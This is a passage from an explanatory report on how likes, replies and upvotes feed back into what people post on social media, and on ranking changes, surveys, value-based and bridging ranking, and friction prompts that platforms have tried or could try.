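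In the second experiment, the participants who had seen neutral tweets earned more likes for neutral choices. Their odds of choosing the rewarded kind rose by 6 per cent a round, compared with 3 per cent for those rewarded for outrage. The outrage group may have had less room to improve, since their odds started at about 5 to 1. Even so, the feedback loop evidently works just as well when neutral choices get the likes.

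*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites earlier research in which each word combining morality and emotion raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20 per cent. People may also copy an exaggerated version of what others feel. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular tweets, and found that readers consistently overestimated their outrage.

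### Later evidence on speed and content

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the general idea that likes affect posting, but give a less consistent picture of how they affect content.

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of when 2,696 Twitter users posted. The models that fitted best combined learning from likes with habit, a tendency to keep posting at the same pace whatever the response. Frequent posters relied more on habit. They also seemed to react less when a post did worse than expected, although the study found little evidence that users in general learn more from good results than bad ones. So the people who post the most may be among the hardest to influence in either direction.

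The most detailed evidence on speed comes from Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*. They analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with US conservatives, and used a list of 1,598 slurs and similar terms to find hate speech. The table shows what followed when a person's hateful messages got more upvotes than usual for that person.

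| Period | Hate in later posts | Hate in later comments |
|---|---|---|
| Next message | Less | Less |
| Next week | More | More |
| Next month | No clear change | No clear change |
| Next three months | No clear change | Less |
| Next six months | No clear change | Less |

These effects were very small. An increase of one standard deviation in upvotes lowered the odds of hate by 4 per cent in the next post and 0.4 per cent in the next comment. Markowitz and Taylor suggest that people often write again before the upvotes have arrived. That would explain finding no immediate effect, but not finding a negative effect.

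It is also uncertain whether upvotes caused the weekly increase. The researchers added up the upvotes on all of a person's hateful messages in a week, so someone who wrote more of them would usually get more upvotes. A quarrel that lasted two weeks could produce the same pattern even if nobody cared about upvotes. Brady's team adjusted for previous outrage, but this analysis doesn't seem to adjust for the previous week's hate.

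Results from other platforms are also mixed. According to Markowitz and Taylor, Yang and colleagues studied Gab, a similar network, and found no significant link between likes on hateful posts and the toxicity of what their authors wrote next. But Rosen and Walther found that likes and supportive replies preceded more hate on X.

Feedback may change politicians' tone but not their choice of topics. Frimer and colleagues (2023) found that members of the US Congress got more likes for uncivil tweets and then became more uncivil. But in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026) looked at 3.4 million tweets by congressional candidates and found no such response in their choice of issues. Tweets about guns, abortion or impeachment got more engagement than tweets about health care or the economy, yet candidates mostly kept to the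 issues voters cared about. Even candidates who gained the most engagement from divisive issues were no more likely to raise them. One reason may be that the extra engagement shrank as candidates returned to the same divisive issue.

### Ranking as a selection environment

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues that even small changes in what each author writes could add up across a platform. When ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what will spread, and this gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. Clementson calls this a selection environment, by analogy with the conditions that decide which organisms thrive.

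If the argument is right, the long-term risks could be serious even though experiments on readers have had mixed results. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did find a shift in opinions over seven weeks. In both experiments, the readers being compared saw posts from the same pool of authors.

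An experiment that moves some readers to a chronological feed can underestimate the effect of engagement-based ranking, because those readers still see posts by people who have learned what the ranker rewards. Suppose 10 per cent of a platform's posts were angry before it introduced ranking, and the figure rose to 15 per cent over several years as people adapted. If the ranker then doubles the angry share of what readers see, to 30 per cent, the experiment compares 30 per cent with 15 and finds a difference of 15 points. Without ranking the figure would have been 10 per cent, so the full effect is 20 points and the experiment misses a quarter of it.

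A longer experiment on scattered readers would have the same problem. To avoid it, researchers would have to change the ranker for a whole community whose members mostly read one another, then follow its authors for long enough to see them adapt. Until someone does, the real effect could be much larger than the rise from 10 to 15 per cent in this example, or it could be zero. The small effects on Twitter and the candidates' steady choice of issues are reasons not to assume it is large.

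### Who changes: the authors or the mix of authors?

The share of angry posts on a platform can rise even if no author becomes angrier. Suppose a group of calm authors and a group of fiery authors each write 100 posts a day. If 10 of the calm group's posts and 50 of the fiery group's posts are angry, the overall share is 60 out of 200, or 30 per cent. The table shows two different ways this share could rise to 40 per cent.

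| | Angry posts by calm authors | Angry posts by fiery authors | Angry share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 30% |
| Everyone gets angrier | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 40% |
| Calm authors post less, fiery authors more | 5 of 50 | 75 of 150 | 40% |

Counting angry posts can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to follow the same authors over time. Readers can also unfollow calm authors and follow angry ones, which changes their feeds without changing what anyone posts. Lin and colleagues simulated authors who change style, so their results can't show which of these happens in practice.

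The Parler study separates changes within a person from differences between people. Over periods of a week to six months, people whose hateful messages got more upvotes in total also posted a larger share of hate. Changes within a person were less consistent and mostly faded or reversed after a week. This suggests who is posting matters more than what people learn from upvotes, though again, people who post more hate have more chances to get upvotes for it.

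*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* reports a field experiment on Twitter that gives stronger evidence that the mix can change. The experiment increased the reach of some users' posts, which raised the engagement they received. Most of these users didn't significantly change their behaviour, but some spent much more time on Twitter and posted more. The Instagram result also supports this, since an 18 per cent shorter wait means about a fifth more posts. If a ranker gives more exposure to authors who write angry posts, and some of them respond by posting more, angry posts become a larger share of the platform's content even if no author's style changes.

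Evidence that authors change their style is weaker. Brady's experiments varied the reward for each kind of tweet, but participants chose from tweets other people had written. The Twitter field experiment used real authors, but it raised the exposure of their posts in general. A better test would randomly give extra exposure to some authors' calm posts and other authors' angry ones, and then check what each author writes next.

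### Dashboards, pay and hidden counts

Some creators adjust to feedback as part of their job. *Audience in the Loop* (2026) describes how this works in micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes, usually watched on phones. Their makers use platform data and viewers' comments to choose topics, revise scripts and decide how to make money. Independent creators often shoot and release episodes as they go, so they can respond quickly to viewers. Most companies shoot in batches and check the platform's analytics afterwards, so even instant data would arrive too late for them to change episodes they have already filmed.

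A live view count could give people who write short posts faster feedback, since it changes before most likes and replies arrive. If Parler users did post again before seeing their upvotes, a faster signal might have influenced the next post. But Turner's evidence suggests that frequent posters, who would see the count most often, are also the most driven by habit.

Payment gives authors another reason to care about view counts, and it can favour posts that are quick to make. Suppose a platform pays $1 per thousand views. An explainer that takes three hours to write and gets 20,000 views earns $20, or $6.67 an hour. A hot take that takes ten minutes and gets 8,000 views earns $8, or $48 an hour. An author who needs the money would write hot takes, even though the explainer attracts far more readers. A bonus for more views would fix this only if it also made up for the extra time.

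However, people respond to likes even without being paid. Lindström and colleagues included the fashion and gardening forums partly because money was less likely to motivate people there, and users still waited 8 to 18 per cent less time between posts when likes were plentiful.

Hiding like counts might weaken the loop, but the effect depends on who can no longer see them. *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* (2020) found that users of a simulated feed were more vulnerable to material from unreliable sources when they could see how many people had liked and shared a post. In *Beyond Likes* (2025), peer feedback made people more likely to choose popular comments, while expert feedback moved them towards better ones. Hiding counts from readers could therefore reduce herding, and authors might then get fewer likes for popular but poor posts.

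That affects authors only indirectly. Instagram and Threads let users hide the number of likes on posts, as Nieman Lab notes, but an author who can still see the total gets the same reward as before. X's change in June 2024 affected this loop even less. According to *When “Likers” Go Private* (2026), it stopped third parties from seeing who had liked a post, while authors could still see the names. To test whether counts drive what people write, a platform would have to hide them from authors. Even then, authors could still read the replies.

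## Changing which reactions the ranker counts

A platform can reward quick reactions less, without slowing anything down, by changing what its ranker counts. Editing the weights takes almost no work, while collecting slower signals, asking people what they value and looking for agreement between groups take more.

### Facebook's points system

Facebook tried the easy method first, announcing in January 2018 that News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", on the theory that people gain more from exchanges with friends than from watching videos alone. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) published the points system used for this change in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without added text 5, and a substantial comment or message 30. Facebook then adjusted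 the points according to whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

These weights favoured reactions that take more effort, as X's do now, but a furious comment could earn as many points as a kind one. According to an internal Facebook report that Hagey and Horwitz quote, one Polish political party estimated that it had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent because of the new system. Authors rarely admit so openly to changing what they write to suit a ranker.

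The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how Facebook changed the weight its ranker gave to the angry emoji. From 2017, one angry reaction counted as much as five likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. The company lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

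So a platform can drop a quick signal and improve the feed with no visible downside. Other signals may be harder to drop. The angry face was the least used emoji reaction, and people who wanted to express anger could still write a comment, which counted for more points.

### X's boost for friends' posts

X made a similar change in July 2026, but to replies, which had already lost much of their weight. When Twitter released its code in 2023, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts. A later list has 13.5, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, thinks that list describes the old system. The file from August 2026 has 5.

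On 13 July, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced "a small tweak" that would show people's posts more often to their mutuals (users who follow each other). Bier said the algorithm had lacked data on mutuals, so replies had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). The announcement did not mention ragebait, content that provokes angry responses.

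Bier, who had left the job by then, brought that up in August in response to the study by Epstein and colleagues. In the statement that 404 Media added to its story, Bier says that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. According to the statement, X gave the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

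Bier published no data to support this result, which would be remarkable for one edit, and didn't say how X had defined or counted ragebait. The size of the boost is also unclear. X's published code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for a mutual's original post, which adds 15 but only quadruples the weight. Either X changed the setting between July and August, or "15x" loosely meant "plus 15".

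The boost lifts other posts above a stranger's hot take without lowering the hot take's own score. With the invented probabilities from before, a hot take about bicycles from an account the viewer doesn't follow scores 0.098. Suppose a friend posts holiday photos, with a 6 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply. Under the old weights the photos score 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 and rank below the hot take. Under the new ones they score 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23 and rank above it. But if the friend posts the hot take, it scores 0.73 and ranks above both. The change therefore puts a mix of holiday photos and arguments with friends in place of arguments with strangers.

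Bier's figure of a tenfold reduction in ragebait is plausible for some users, although the evidence is anecdotal and comes mostly from people who were delighted. In thezvi's own feed, followed accounts supplied 37 per cent of the first 300 items after the change, up from 27 per cent in April, so the share from strangers fell by about a seventh, from 73 to 63 per cent. If ragebait came from strangers and fell in proportion, it would also have dropped by only a seventh. Other feeds seem to have changed much more. In February, Jonathan Stray and two other people had found that followed accounts supplied between 5 and 16 per cent of their feeds, and one user whom thezvi quotes put the figure at about 90 per cent after the change. A feed that went from 11 per cent to 90 would lose almost nine tenths of its posts from strangers, which is close to a tenfold reduction.

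X was also making other changes in July. Three days after the announcement, *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was using its AI system, Grok, to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing programme for soliciting engagement. A comparison of June with August would mix the effects of both changes.

Some of the users thezvi quotes complained that, with the boost, they now saw only mutuals and missed good posts from elsewhere. One asked for a mix of 90 per cent mutuals and 10 per cent other accounts.

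### Separating angry replies from the rest

Favouring friends deals with angry replies indirectly. To deal with them more directly, thezvi proposes having Grok read every reply and quote and judge whether its writer is glad the original post exists. The ranker could then predict the two kinds of reply separately and give little or no weight to those from people who aren't glad.

In the example where neither author is a friend and the hot take leads by 0.130 to 0.095, predicted replies contribute 0.200 to the hot take's score. If Grok classed more than 17.5 per cent of those replies as unwelcome, and the ranker ignored them, the explainer would rank first. X wouldn't have to wait longer for its data, since Grok could read each reply as soon as it arrived. But Grok would sometimes misjudge replies. It might miss the sarcasm in "thanks for this", or class a furious reply to a report about corruption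 as unwelcome when the reader is angry with the politician and grateful for the report.

X has built a cruder system. According to Mick, the code from late November 2026 includes labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and a post with the reply label gets no points for predicted replies. X checks the labels of the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed. Mick expects the rule is live but can't confirm it, because the last switch isn't in the public code. Without its reply points, the bicycle post would score −0.07 and drop out of contention. But that post only states an opinion, and labels that catch "reply if you agree" may miss an opinion that gets replies because it annoys people.

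A high weight also gives people a reason to fake a signal. X's code now refers to a check for "copy link bait", because copying a link carries a weight of 20 and authors have begun to ask readers to do it. Copying a link once took readers some thought, but when they do it because the author asked, it is a favour to the author. X has also tried to reduce the financial incentive to fake reactions. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reports that replies no longer count towards revenue sharing, a change meant to break up "reply rings", whose members reply to one another for pay.

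One of the labels Mick describes is based on reaction time. X can mark a reply as "fast reply spam" if someone posts it within seconds under a stranger's post that didn't mention them, and the label restricts the reply for 30 days. As Mick describes it, the rule affects only the reply, but X could use the same timer to discount very quick replies when it ranks the original post. This would be crude, because it would discount an expert's ten-second correction and still count an insult that a troll spent an hour writing. But it would test the case against quick reactions more directly than any reweighting so far.

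*Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide, 20 October 2026) reported two further changes, intended to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, so X evidently isn't satisfied with its weights.

### Surveys and quality ratings

Weights can only rebalance the reactions a platform already records, but the platform can also ask people whether they valued a post. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, explains in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the company trains a model on these ratings to predict how everyone else would have answered.

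A survey prediction can fit into the same sum as likes and replies. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 60 per cent of people would say the explainer was worth their time and 20 per cent would say so of the hot take. If the ranker adds the predicted chance of a "yes" with weight w, the scores become

explainer = 0.095 + 0.6w

hot take = 0.130 + 0.2w

and the explainer ranks first once w exceeds 0.0875. That is less than a fifth of the weight of a like. The survey term needs so little weight because 20 or 60 per cent of people would say "yes" if asked, while only a few per cent tap anything.

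The prediction has to be accurate, however. Survey answers are scarce, and a model trained on little data tends to predict close to the average for every post. If it estimated 45 per cent for the explainer and 35 per cent for the hot take, w would have to be four times as large to change the order. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't, and a larger weight would magnify any resulting bias.

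*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, 2020) describes a test of such a term. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model on the answers, and demoted the posts that the model predicted people would call bad. The feed improved, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then tried a milder demotion, which left more of the objectionable posts in place and didn't reduce visits.

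The same article reports that after the US election in November 2020, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its internal quality scores for news publishers, and mainstream outlets gained visibility at the expense of highly partisan pages. Unlike surveys, publisher ratings are ready before anyone reacts to a post, so they can affect its ranking from the first minute. But they don't cover posts by ordinary people, who write most hot takes, and somebody has to decide which publishers are good.

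*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) grew out of a day-long workshop of platform staff and academics. It found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, the share of users who keep coming back. It also found that platforms could increase retention further by adding measures of quality and surveys about individual posts. This is more hopeful than the result of the "bad for the world" test, in which Facebook lost visits, but the two findings are compatible. Facebook's first version may have demoted too much, and a change can reduce visits this month while keeping more users over a year.

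Cunningham and colleagues say that changes to ranking can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift satisfaction, well-being or polarisation by enough to show up in an ordinary experiment. A platform that adds surveys to its ranker might therefore improve the feed and still find no evidence that users are happier.

### What a return visit reveals

People who ignore surveys still reveal something by coming back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose to infer value from the timing of return visits. Their model assumes that each thing a person sees makes a return more likely in two ways. Instant gratification has a strong effect that fades quickly, while real usefulness has an effect that lasts. The rate of return visits adds these effects together:

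extra visits per day after time t = s × exp(−t/short time) + u × exp(−t/long time)

Here s is the strength of the impulse and u is the lasting value. The table shows what happens if the impulse fades over about 6 hours and the lasting effect over about 10 days. The hot take has s = 1 and u = 0.05, and the explainer has s = 0.2 and u = 0.15. All of these numbers are invented.

| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day from the hot take | Extra visits per day from the explainer |
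|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1 day | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 3 days | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 7 days | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In the first hour, the hot take brings people back almost three times as often as the explainer. The curves cross after about 13 hours, and in the long run the explainer produces roughly twice as many extra visits (1.55 compared with 0.75). A platform that counted only same-day returns would wrongly favor the hot take, so this signal helps only if the platform waits. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, an analyst can separate the two effects even though the platform observes only their sum.

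They tested the method on simulated data generated to fit the model's assumptions. In real use, someone may see 200 posts in an evening and return the next day because of one of them, or because of a message from a friend, and working out how much each contributed takes an enormous amount of data. The method also treats whatever keeps people coming back over the long term as valuable to them, so a user who has checked the app every morning for years out of habit would look very satisfied. In the potato-chip model too, people come back whether a session is worth a lot to them or almost nothing.

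### Ranking by stated values

With surveys and return visits, the platform still has to infer what people want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, describes a method that lets users state it directly. The method uses 19 values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, the same ones used in Epstein and colleagues' audit of X. An AI model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The system multiplies each score by the weight for that value, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals.

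Suppose a user who cares about safety gives the value "societal security" a weight of 1. The bicycle hot take scores 5 on that value and the junction explainer scores 3, so the hot take ranks first. If the user also gives "power" a weight of −1, and the hot take scores 3 on it while the explainer scores 0, the hot take's total falls to 2 and the explainer, still at 3, ranks first. Hot takes often express values very strongly, so ranking by values won't keep them out unless users know which values to turn down.

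GPT-4o's labels are about as good as a human rater's. On 4,562 posts that several people had also rated, its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single human rater typically differed from the others by 1.07. Each post's label is the same for every user, so a platform would need to score each post only once and could rerank posts for millions of users with simple arithmetic.

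In the first experiment, 141 X users filled in a 57-question survey about their values. The researchers took about 270 posts from each person's "For You" feed and made two feeds of 20 posts, one with X's top choices and one with the posts that most strongly expressed a value the person held. Participants identified the value-based feed 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They identified it every time when the value was protecting nature, but only 47 per cent of the time when it was avoiding upsetting others, which is hard to spot in a post. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set how much weight each value received. The resulting feeds became harder to recognise as people combined more values, although this effect levelled off.

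These experiments show that people can see the sliders' effect, but not that they prefer the result, let alone that they would prefer it after a month. The system also works only with posts that X has chosen for the "For You" feed, so it can't bring back a good post that the engagement-based search left out. And it gives a post that attacks a value a score of 0, the same as a post unrelated to that value, so a user who values tolerance can only ask for fewer intolerant posts by turning down some other value those posts express.

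The method's great advantage in dealing with quick reactions is that a reply typed in anger doesn't change the sliders. The weights change only when the user moves them, which breaks the loop from reaction to ranking at this stage, although reactions still affect which posts X chooses.

Changing which reactions the ranker counts would not free anyone's feed of bias. Ziv Epstein, who co-wrote the paper, told 404 Media that a world in which everyone sees only posts that match their values would be "a very scary and dark reality". The stated-preference timeline that Milli and colleagues built on Twitter leaned towards users' own political side. Epstein speculates that many people would choose to see a wide range of views if they stopped to think about it, but he has no data on this. A platform could offer a separate slider for variety and see how many people use it. The number may be small,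 since Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use the controls platforms already offer.

### The effort of steering a ranker

Users without sliders can still steer a ranker by choosing what to react to, though this takes discipline. thezvi follows only about 300 accounts, treats every like as training data for the algorithm, and advises readers not to like anything they don't want more of.

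Shirali's *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* works out how long a person has to keep this up. The user's deliberate side decides whether to open each item, but impulse decides how long the user then stays. The ranker wants as much of the user's time as possible. If tempting videos hold someone for ten minutes and useful ones for four, the ranker will go on recommending the tempting ones unless the user opens fewer than 40 per cent of them, because only then do they yield less than four minutes each on average. In general, the user has to open tempting items at a rate below

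time spent on a useful item ÷ time spent on a tempting item

Users who refuse tempting videos give up some enjoyment, since those videos are still worth something to them. In a simplified version of the model, suppose a tempting video is worth 2 points to the user and a useful one 3, and the ranker switches to useful videos after the user has refused five tempting ones in a row. The user loses 10 points by refusing and then gains 1 extra point per video, so refusing leaves them better off only after 15 videos in total. Someone who looks only ten videos ahead will sensibly give in. Shirali proves that the full model has a critical horizon of this kind. Users who look further ahead than that steer the ranker toward their own interests, while the rest end up serving its objective.

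The horizon also depends on other users. If most of them like the tempting videos, the ranker initially predicts that a new user will too, and the new user has to refuse more of them before that prediction reverses.

A small, slightly annoying button can make the horizon much shorter. Suppose the user can watch the tempting video and then tap "less like this", at a loss of 0.5. Five taps add up to a loss of 2.5 instead of 10, and the user has made it up by the eighth video. The button works because tapping it takes effort, so only people who mean it will bother. X's "not interested" option is one example. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed its high weight in 2023, because people could improve their feeds by spending a little time training the algorithm on what they didn't want, but argued that more explicit controls would be far better.

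The model also gives a reason to keep loop delays short, because slowing the loop would make it harder for people to correct a feed they dislike. Its ranker learns after every item. If it learned only overnight, and the user saw 100 videos a day, the user would have to refuse all 100 before the feed changed. On the same numbers, the benefit would outweigh the effort after 300 videos instead of 15. But fast learning can also go wrong. An X user whom thezvi quotes liked one penguin picture and immediately got a feed that was 80 per cent penguins.

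### Agreement between people who usually disagree

The last method ignores how much reaction a post gets and looks at who approves of it. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides of a divide both rate well. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the scoring in *Birdwatch*, named after an early version of the feature. The system predicts each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

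rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system learns the viewpoints from the ratings alone, by finding the numbers that best reproduce them. The viewpoint usually comes to resemble the left–right divide, because that explains most of the disagreement. The system also penalises large values for helpfulness more heavily than large values for viewpoint. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and counts only the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain towards a note's helpfulness.

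The same sum could rank posts. Suppose 80 drivers (viewpoint +1) and 20 cyclists (viewpoint −1) rate the two posts about traffic. Assume they are all equally generous and the average in the formula is 0.2.

| | Hot take | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' rating | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cyclists' rating | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Mean of all 100 ratings | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Post's viewpoint | +0.4 | 0 |
| Post's helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 |

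The hot take has a higher simple mean because there are more drivers, but the explainer has a clearly higher bridging score. Community Notes normally requires a helpfulness of at least 0.4 before it shows a note to everyone, and only the explainer would meet that threshold.

The evidence for notes is good. In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes the system selected informed people better than those chosen by simpler methods. They also found that people on Twitter who saw a selected note were less likely to share the post. There is less public evidence for whole feeds, but Cunningham and colleagues conclude that "diverse engagement", meaning reactions from people who differ from one another, is an effective sign of quality.

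Bridging can also rank posts that deserve attention too low. A true report that embarrasses one side will get poor ratings from that side, and the formula will treat the disagreement as a matter of viewpoint. Because the model has a single scale, it also mainly captures the largest divide. A left–right score would miss a dispute between drivers and cyclists over a post about bicycles if left and right agreed about the post.

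Bridging also doesn't remove the general advantage of quick reactions, because it filters out only the ones that divide people. A video of a kitten falling off a sofa gets instant likes from people on all sides, so it ranks well under bridging, but people may still regret spending an evening on such videos.

It is also slow. Suppose 1 viewer in 100 rates a post, a tenth of the viewers are cyclists, and the system needs at least five ratings from each side. It would have to show the post about 5,000 times to get five ratings from cyclists. If 4 per cent of viewers tap "like", a ranker that counts likes would have its first five after about 125 showings. The engagement-based ranker adds to the delay by first showing the post to people who are likely to react, and nearly all of them may be on one side. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*,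 Chuai and colleagues (2024) report no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after Community Notes was introduced. They suggest that the notes arrive too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

A platform could train a model to predict bridging scores from a post's text, as YouTube predicts survey answers, and use the prediction from the first minute. That should work for arguments people have had many times before, such as the one about bicycles. When a subject is new, nobody knows who will agree with whom, so the platform has to either limit the post's reach until both sides have seen it or rank it by the early reactions.

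## Adding delay before people react and before posts spread

A platform can delay its own response to a new post by limiting the post's reach until slower reactions arrive. It can also delay people by adding a step or a short wait before they reply or share, which designers call friction.

Friction gives people a moment to think, so it acts on the first link in the argument about quick reactions, the gap between quick reactions and considered judgements. Slowing the system lets more of the slower reactions come in before the ranker responds, though people react as hastily as before. It acts mainly on the fourth link, the claim that a short loop delay makes the shift towards provocative posts worse. The evidence is much better for friction than for slowing the system, because Twitter and Facebook have tested friction on large numbers of users.

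### Opening the article first

In June 2020, Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to open an article before retweeting it. The prompt appeared when someone tried to share a link they hadn't opened on Twitter. Fortune (2020) reported that it covered only Android phones at first.

Three months later, Twitter announced that people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing the prompt, and that 33 per cent more people opened an article before retweeting it. Some then decided not to retweet. TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* repeats these figures, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how many people opened articles before the change. If 30 people in 100 had done so, a 33 per cent rise would bring the number to about 40, leaving 60 who still had not. Twitter's announcement also gave no figure for how many retweets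 the prompt prevented, and people can open an article without reading it.

The prompt does little to slow hot takes. A one-sentence post about banning bicycles contains no link, so people can share it as fast as ever. The explainer about junctions probably does link to an article, so the prompt would slow the post that takes more thought.

It could also lower the explainer's recorded share rate. Someone who follows the prompt's advice and reads for 20 minutes may share the post after a short attribution window has closed. A platform that asks people to take their time therefore needs an attribution window long enough for its ranker to count these later shares.

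### A pause before an offensive reply

Twitter's test of a prompt on replies is much better documented. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a screen that appeared when someone pressed "Reply" and software judged the text likely to be offensive. The screen showed the reply again and let the user edit it, delete it or post it unchanged. Twitter had five people judge each of 1,929 flagged replies, and a majority called the reply toxic in 95 per cent of cases.

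The experiment ran for six weeks from February 2021 and included 219,052 users who wrote at least one such reply. A randomly chosen half never saw the prompt, while the rest could see it up to twice a day.

| Average per user over six weeks | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent | 6.20 | 5.80 |
| All replies sent | 198.8 | 201.5 |
| Tweets deleted after posting | 17.96 | 18.02 |

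The prompt reduced offensive replies by 6.4 per cent, far more than chance would explain. People kept replying about as often as before, which is encouraging for a platform worried about losing activity.

The result for deletions is less encouraging. Katsaros and colleagues expected people who had paused to regret fewer of their tweets and so delete fewer, but found no difference. Deletions are the closest measure of considered judgement in this experiment, but they are noisy, since people delete tweets for many reasons, and 0.4 fewer offensive replies per person would hardly show up among 18 deletions.

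When people saw the prompt, they cancelled 9 per cent of the replies, revised 22 per cent and sent 69 per cent unchanged. These percentages overstate the prompt's effect. Users in the prompted half wrote about 1.9 qualifying replies each, so they should have cancelled or revised about 0.6 each, but they sent only 0.4 fewer offensive replies each than users in the other half. Some of the revised replies must still have been offensive, or people must have sent other offensive replies instead.

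The prompt seems to have had some effect beyond the replies that triggered it. The prompted half wrote about 6 per cent fewer qualifying replies in the first place and received fewer offensive replies.

Users partly learned to click through the prompt, which is a common objection to friction. They were most likely to revise or cancel a reply the first time they saw the prompt, and with each further prompt they sent more replies unchanged. Frequent offenders revised or cancelled at their first prompt about as often as people who saw only one, so the decline probably reflects familiarity with the prompt more than a difference between polite and rude users. Almost two thirds of users wrote only one qualifying reply in the six weeks, and familiarity would take some time to become a problem for them.

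Fewer offensive replies would not necessarily change what a ranker shows. In the earlier example with X's weights, the explainer overtakes the hot take only if the hot take loses more than 17.5 per cent of its predicted replies. Even if every reply to the hot take triggered the prompt and people cancelled 9 per cent of them, the hot take would still rank first. Revising replies would not lower its score, because revised replies count as much as rude ones.

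### A comment box on every retweet

Twitter tried friction on a larger scale before the 2020 US election. From 20 October, anyone who pressed "Retweet" got a comment box, and adding a comment turned the retweet into a quote. People could leave the box empty and share the post as usual, so the change only required an extra tap.

Twitter reported in November that retweets had fallen by 23 per cent, quotes had risen by 26 per cent, and overall sharing had fallen by 20 per cent. It had hoped for more thoughtful sharing, but 45 per cent of the quotes contained a single-word affirmation and 70 per cent had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter restored the old retweet button in December.

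One extra tap can reduce sharing by a fifth, but it doesn't make people think. It's less clear whether the shares it prevented were the ones worth preventing. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, analysed more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that sharing fell more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones. Conservative users responded less to the change. Adding the same friction to every post can therefore alter the mix of posts that people share in ways the platform didn't choose.

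It can also interact badly with the ranker. Twitter's percentages imply that for every 100 retweets and about 6.5 quotes before the change, there would have been 77 retweets and 8.2 quotes afterwards. With X's weights from August 2026, where a repost counts 1 and a quote counts 5, the combined points would fall from 132.5 to 118, or by 11 per cent. Sharing would fall by a fifth, but the points would fall only about half as much because some people had switched to quoting, which has a higher weight.

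Simulations also suggest that friction alone isn't enough. In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), Jahn and colleagues made sharing more cumbersome for simulated users, who then shared fewer posts, but the average quality stayed the same. Quality improved significantly when the friction also taught users to recognise good posts. They proposed adding a short lesson or quiz about the platform's rules, then running a field experiment. The simulation assumed that people would learn from the lesson, and this assumption most needs testing.

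### Asking whether a headline is true

A prompt can direct people's attention to one question instead of just slowing them down. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) found that people were good at telling true headlines from false ones when asked about accuracy. When asked what they would share, people paid much less attention to the truth, even though they said they valued accuracy. This is strong evidence that a decision to share can differ from a considered judgement, at least for news.

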